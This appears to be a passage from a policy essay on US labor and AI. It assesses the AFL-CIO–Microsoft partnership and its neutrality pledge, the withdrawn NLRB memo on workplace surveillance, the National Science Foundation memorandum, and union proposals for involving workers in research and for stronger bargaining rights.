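But Waymo has also had a failure much like those the drivers warned about. In December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. The company temporarily suspended its service in the city. A system can be much safer than people on an average mile and still, in an unusual situation, do something that hardly any professional driver would do. Consulting drivers might not have prevented the stalling, because Waymo's engineers must have known that traffic lights can fail. They may have lacked a reliable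 solution rather than a warning.

None of this settles whether buses can run without drivers, because a bus is larger than a car and its passengers may be standing. In Streetsblog USA's *Will Autonomous Buses Force Drivers Out of a Job* (2022), Nikolas Martelaro, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, called buses with nobody behind the wheel "quite far away." Although Waymo's record is for cars, it makes that forecast less certain than it was.

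It has even less bearing on helping passengers. A perfect driving system would still not fasten a wheelchair or calm a fight. That is a strong reason to keep a trained person on board, but the person would not have to be a driver. A transit agency could let the software drive and hire an attendant, perhaps for lower pay. Ballantyne's evidence about passengers therefore supports keeping this help on board more than it supports keeping drivers, whose unions would have to bargain to protect their jobs.

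### The labor board memo and the House hearing

Surveillance raises a separate legal question, because federal law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, with or without a union. On October 31, 2022, Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, told the board's regional offices how she wanted to apply that law to electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. As the board's chief prosecutor, she could decide which cases to bring but could not make the law.

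Abruzzo wanted the board to presume a violation if an employer's practices, "viewed as a whole," would tend to keep a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could defend itself by showing that its business need outweighed workers' rights. Even if that defense succeeded, the employer would normally have to tell workers what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information.

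The memo was in force when Ballantyne wrote to the Senate, but Abruzzo's acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew it in February 2025. Workers lost a prosecutor who had promised to press the memo's argument. The underlying law has not changed, and an employer still may not spy on union organizing.

The memo came up again on February 3, 2026, at a House subcommittee hearing on adopting AI at work. Kelley (2026), a former federal labor official and a lawyer at Littler Mendelson, which represents employers, testified that the memo left key terms undefined and gave employers no way to know what was allowed. He added that employers monitor staff partly to meet other legal duties, such as preventing harassment and finding safety hazards. WLEN's *Walberg calls AI labor concerns a “Halloween scare” during House hearing* reported that Tim Walberg, who chairs the full committee, agreed with Kelley's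 description of the memo as a "Halloween scare."

Kelley has a point about vagueness, since a company that tracks its delivery vans could not easily have worked out whether its practices "as a whole" would discourage a reasonable driver from talking to a union. He is less convincing when he calls the use of algorithms against unions "largely theoretical" because he has never encountered it. Employers have little reason to announce it, and researchers have studied a real case. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a paper on how digital technology helps employers fight unions, cites Teke Wiggin's 2025 study of the part algorithmic management played in Amazon's campaign against the union at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama.

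Goldman, a former Labor Department official now at the workers' rights group Workshop, defended such rules. She argued that workers who know their boss tracks every movement will reasonably fear that the boss can see them organizing too, even if nobody is looking for it. She asked Congress to fund the enforcement agencies properly, require employers to disclose their use of AI and keep humans involved in important decisions.

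She and Kelley agree that existing law covers a good deal of AI misconduct, but they differ over whether that is enough. Disclosure seems to matter most here, because workers cannot complain about monitoring they do not know about. Kelley cites New York City's 2023 law on automated hiring tools, which requires bias audits and notices to applicants, as a warning against new rules. A study of 391 employers there found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice, and the city had received no complaints. But the law exempts employers that keep a human in the decision, and the agency in charge cannot investigate on its own. The law's failure may therefore be a better argument for writing such laws carefully than for doing without them.

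## The Microsoft agreement and the federal measures Ballantyne sought

While Ballantyne ran its Technology Institute, the AFL-CIO sought a say in AI for unions both by making a deal with a company that builds the technology and by trying to persuade the government to require union involvement. On December 11, 2023, seven weeks after her statement to the Senate, the federation and Microsoft announced what they called the first partnership on AI between a labor organization and a technology company.

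### What Microsoft promised

In the joint announcement, Microsoft (2023) committed to three goals. It would teach union leaders and workers about AI, starting that winter, and hold workshops for particular occupations through 2026. It would collect their concerns and suggestions for its developers, mainly at labor summits it would host. It would also join the federation in lobbying for skills training, including more apprenticeships and more money for career and technical education.

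The summits come closest to what Ballantyne wanted, because they bring workers together with the people who design the products. The two sides spoke of "co-design," but nothing they have published obliges Microsoft to act on what workers tell it, or to explain why it didn't.

The deal also included a *neutrality agreement*, an employer's promise not to oppose its employees' efforts to form or join a union. Such a promise is worth a good deal in the United States, where employers may legally campaign against unions. They spent $1.7 billion on stopping them in 2025, according to Brady (2026), in *Can unions power the AI economy?*

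The agreement covers about 100,000 US-based Microsoft workers, according to *New York Times*, Milne's summary of that newspaper's report. The CHRO Association, which represents personnel chiefs, thought it was perhaps the broadest such pledge by a major American company. In a Reuters interview that appears in the Ohio AFL-CIO's *Microsoft, AFL-CIO Reach Deal on AI, Labor Neutrality*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the agreement would also guide the company when "employees of suppliers" wanted a union. It is unclear what Microsoft could do in such a case beyond pressing the supplier, which employs the workers and makes its own decisions about unions.

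Under Microsoft's promise of neutrality, employees still have to choose a union and negotiate a contract, and Microsoft can refuse any particular clause on AI as long as it bargains in good faith. The promise does not help people who use Microsoft's software at other companies, who make up most of its users. An insurance clerk whose employer buys a Microsoft assistant, for example, gains no right to discuss how managers will use it to measure her work.

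It is also unclear whether the federation could enforce the promise. Microsoft's earlier neutrality agreement for the game company Activision Blizzard was legally binding, according to *Microsoft, AFL-CIO reach deal on AI, labor neutrality*, a Reuters report in Zee Business. Davalos and Eidelson (2023), in *Microsoft and Labor Unions Form 'Historic' Alliance on AI*, describe the neutrality terms in the 2023 deal as a "template", which suggests each union would have to turn them into its own agreement.

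### Ballantyne's part in the deal

There is no public evidence that Ballantyne negotiated the agreement. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told Brady that it came about after she and Smith met and found common ground. The announcement quotes only Shuler and Smith, and Ballantyne's Data & Society biography does not mention the deal. But her institute was to develop training material with Microsoft under the agreement, so she probably helped carry it out. In 2024 she and her co-authors recommended partnerships of this kind as a promising way to bring workers into research and development.

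The institute's statement for the September 2024 Senate hearing on preparing workers for AI (Senate Hearing 118-474) also describes the Microsoft agreement. The Senate HELP Committee printed the statement without a signature or an author's name, while the letters beside it, from a retail trade group and a nurses' union, both carry the names of the officials who sent them. As director, Ballantyne may have drafted or approved the statement, but without better evidence it should be cited only as the institute's.

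### The summit and its results

The first known summit took place over two days in 2024 at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. GeekWire reported that leaders of unions for teachers, nurses, electricians, public employees, communications workers and entertainers attended, and that the event was closed to the press. Asked how union feedback would influence products, Smith mentioned work with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) on automating basic tasks, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint presentations.

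This is a weak example because Microsoft had announced in March 2023, nine months before the agreement, AI software that could turn documents into slides. Teachers may have helped adapt it to their needs, but the basic idea was not theirs. Neither side has since published a list of workers' suggestions or of products that Microsoft changed because of them. Shuler said at the summit that no disagreements had come up yet, which could mean the talks were going well or had not reached anything difficult.

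Union contracts are a better-documented result, though most of the credit belongs to others. In December 2023, the CWA won a tentative agreement on AI for 376 workers at ZeniMax, a game company that Microsoft owns. It committed ZeniMax to "human-centered" uses of AI and six guiding principles. It also required the company to notify the union when AI might affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if asked. People's World's *Early victory on the AI front* called the timing coincidental. The workers had formed their union almost a year earlier, under a separate neutrality arrangement between Microsoft and the CWA.

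They ratified a full contract only in 2025, after a one-day strike the previous November. By then more than 2,000 Microsoft game workers had joined the union, according to the CWA. In 2026 over 60 quality assurance workers at Blizzard ratified the third union contract at a Microsoft company, according to CWA District 2-13's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard*. The contract's AI rules are meant to ensure that the technology "supports, not replaces or harms" workers, according to CWA District 6's *Blizzard Quality Assurance Workers Ratify Video Game Union Contract With Microsoft*. These contracts are good evidence that neutrality helps workers organize and bargain, but no evidence that the labor summits accomplished anything.

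Training has also grown. In April 2026 Microsoft and the federation of building trades unions began offering construction workers free courses in AI literacy, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). Microsoft has an interest in the training because it needs electricians and pipefitters for its data centers, and union leaders told Axios that union involvement could ease local opposition to the projects.

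The most concrete promise about a product came in September 2026, when Microsoft agreed with the AFT not to use school data to train AI. Bonk (2026), in *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union to not use school data*, presented the deal as unions stepping in where federal protections are missing. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026) reported that Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised the unions but criticized Congress for leaving the job to them. The AFT had been part of the 2023 plan and its president attended the 2024 summit, so the earlier partnership plausibly helped, though neither fact proves that it led to the deal.

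The goal of lobbying together has produced the least. Shuler told Brady in June 2026 that the two organizations were working on training and on policies for responsible AI, but there is no sign of a joint bill or detailed joint proposal.

### A model, or mostly consultation?

Rebecca Givan, a labor scholar at Rutgers, said the size and influence of the two organizations would make employers more likely to include any guidelines they agreed on in union contracts, according to SHRM, an association of personnel managers. Matthew Loeb, then president of the stage and film workers' union, told People's World that the agreement was an "encouraging avenue" for working with technology leaders. At the launch, Smith predicted that other companies would be "quick to follow" if it succeeded, GeekWire reported. Two and a half years later, Shuler still wished more chief executives would do the same.

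The best argument for copying the Microsoft agreement may be the information it gives unions. A union that does not understand a system cannot bargain over it very well, and the company that made the system can explain it better than almost anyone. In Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership*, Philip Freeman, then a research trainee at a European trade union institute, wrote that European unions should learn from this part of the deal. He also wanted them to build their own technical expertise, which seems wise because the company explaining the systems also sells them.

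Freeman had serious doubts about the rest. The parties had not published the terms, and the deal did not appear to be a binding contract, so the federation depended on Microsoft's goodwill. He also asked whether OpenAI, whose models Microsoft used in its products, would take part. A complaint about a confusing screen could go straight to Microsoft's designers, but OpenAI might have to answer one about how the model behaved.

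National Nurses United went further in its letter to the Senate HELP Committee. The union did not mention Microsoft, but argued that such partnerships in health care benefit the employer and cannot replace regulation. It wanted a government agency to test AI systems before hospitals could buy them, and unions to have the right to bargain before an employer selects one. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, described a backlash from rank-and-file members of other unions against leaders who embrace the technology.

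Microsoft also had its own reasons. It changed its approach to unions in 2022, while it needed regulators to approve its $68.7 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard. In the labor principles it published that year, it told employees they would "never need to organize" to talk to its leaders. Self-interest did not rule out keeping its promise, and Microsoft has signed union contracts. But unions had not taken hold among its core American engineers and office staff by the time of the summit, so Microsoft had not yet had to keep the promise where doing so would be hardest.

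On the evidence so far, the neutrality agreement is worth copying. The AI partnership is mostly consultation, and other unions would benefit from asking for published terms and a duty for the employer to respond to workers' suggestions.

### Union partners in public research

The agreement covers only Microsoft, and Ballantyne also asked the federal government to act. In 2024 she, Forlizzi and Weise made four main requests: union partners for researchers who receive public money for new technology, grants to help pay for those partnerships, better data on jobs and technology, and stronger bargaining rights.

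The request for union partners builds on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for its subsidies to computer-chip factories. The act also directs the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, to bring workers' perspectives into its programs by working with labor organizations. The AFL-CIO had campaigned for this, and in a letter to House members it supported an earlier bill that would have given the foundation a similar duty (AFL-CIO, 2021).

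However, the duty falls on the foundation, not on each researcher it funds. Under Ballantyne's proposal, for example, a university team applying for a grant to build hospital scheduling software would have to find a union partner before it got the money.

The act also created regional technology hubs, groups of local organizations that compete for federal money to develop an industry. As Ballantyne and her co-authors describe the rules, a hub must include labor "or" workforce training organizations. The "or" weakens the provision considerably, because a region could meet the requirement with a training provider and no union. The program had $504 million to spend at the time. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a later round of awards, worth $210 million to six more hubs, and said it would hold a new competition.

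Requiring a union partner for every grant would be hard to justify, because some research has no obvious group of workers attached to it, and in many occupations almost nobody belongs to a union. The idea makes more sense for projects intended for a particular kind of workplace. It is also less radical than it may sound, because every proposal to the foundation must already discuss how the research will benefit society, as Shalin Jyotishi notes in *Workers and Technology*, the replies to Ballantyne's article in Issues in Science and Technology.

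More broadly, Jyotishi argued that universities and companies lack the skills, incentives and resources to work with the public, so Ballantyne's plan would need money to build them. He named several NSF programs that could be adapted. His own organization, New America, had just begun a similar project with the foundation for community colleges, so he knew the problem well but also had a stake in this kind of funding. He is surely right about the need for money, because without it a requirement would probably produce only letters of support from unions, which researchers would attach to their applications and then ignore. There is no sign that NSF has since created a grant program specifically for union partnerships.

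### The memorandum with the National Science Foundation

In September 2024 the foundation signed a five-year memorandum of understanding with the AFL-CIO and the Technology Institute. They agreed to share information about funding priorities and to coordinate programs, outreach and science education. A Politico story that Craig (2024) shared with union members in *Today's AFL-CIO press clips* reported that the two sides would explore how labor could consult on research in fields such as AI and quantum computing. Jyotishi (2024), in *Labor Meets Science Policy*, suggested the agreement as a model for other agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health.

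This was a success for Ballantyne because it gave her institute a formal connection to a major research funder. The two sides could share information about priorities, but the institute did not gain a vote on grants or the power to set those priorities. Other officials noticed the partnership, and NIST mentioned it in a plan for training semiconductor workers. No published research project or change in grant rules can be traced to the partnership.

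It is unclear whether anyone still uses the memorandum. Its five-year term runs until 2029, and neither side seems to have announced an end to it, but the foundation changed a great deal in 2025, when it canceled more than a thousand grants. In 2026 the foundation made a newer agreement about AI and workers with the U.S. Department of Labor. The department's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) commits the two agencies to cooperate on research, education and workforce development. A related program to expand access to AI tools and training has up to $224 million, according to the department's *US Department of Labor, National Science Foundation announce collaborative efforts*. The program could help many people use AI at work, but Ballantyne had asked for workers to have a part in deciding what researchers build.

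### Better data and stronger bargaining rights

Ballantyne's request for data is modest and easy to support. Companies do not have to report publicly which jobs their employees do, so officials cannot easily see where technology is changing work. She and her co-authors asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to regularly update its 2022 report on occupations thought to be at risk from automation. They also wanted better surveys and regional figures, and a standard way to classify the tasks within a job. Two companies can employ "billing clerks" while only one uses software to do most of the billing, and a count of job titles would not show the difference.

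Members of Congress have since introduced bills on this. In November 2025, for example, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. That would help, although a company may not know whether AI caused a layoff, or may prefer to blame something else.

Bargaining rights are the most important of the four requests and the hardest to win politically. Union partners in research could influence a few products, but a right to bargain would let workers negotiate over any product their employer bought. Progress has been poor, and on November 30, 2026, the Technology Institute and the Economic Policy Institute were still urging lawmakers to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act. In 2025, President Trump had issued an executive order that ended collective bargaining for many federal employees.

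### What the AFL-CIO asked for after she left

The federation's October 2025 principles and a 2026 letter to Congress overlap with Ballantyne's requests, but both came out after she left. The principles, in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set eight priorities for employers and governments. The letter came from 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO and its institute, and two more signed later. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces the full letter and lists its signatories, who include neither Ballantyne nor New America.

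| Ballantyne's request | AFL-CIO principles, 2025 | Letter to Congress, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Union partners in publicly funded research | Yes, as a requirement | No |
| Grants to support those partnerships | No | No |
| Better public data on jobs and technology | No | Praise for bills on labor-market data |
| Stronger bargaining rights | Yes, as the first priority | Only a general call for strong labor protections |

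The principles leave her central idea about research nearly unchanged but go much further on how employers use AI. The federation wants data collection to require workers' consent, a human to review automated decisions, and workers to be able to appeal when software affects their pay, schedule or job. It also calls for copyright protection for performers and writers and financial penalties when AI systems harm people. Ballantyne shared many of these concerns, but the specific demands should not be attributed to her.

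The letter is mainly about who gets to regulate AI. President Trump had issued an executive order in December 2025 to block state AI laws, and the signatories asked Congress to set a national minimum that states could exceed. The letter drops research partnerships, her most distinctive proposal. The omission is understandable in a short letter from groups as varied as Oxfam America and the Writers Guild, but it also suggests that other proposals united a coalition more easily.

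None of the new protections against workplace AI in these documents has become federal law. The signatories complained that the Senate had still not considered comprehensive AI legislation nearly two years after its working group published a roadmap. Older laws on discrimination, safety and union activity still apply when an employer uses software, but the labor board memo that would have applied one of them more firmly to surveillance is no longer in effect. The CHIPS and Science Act's labor provisions became law in 2022, before Ballantyne spoke to the Senate. They give unions a way to take part in some public research programs but do not limit how employers may use AI.
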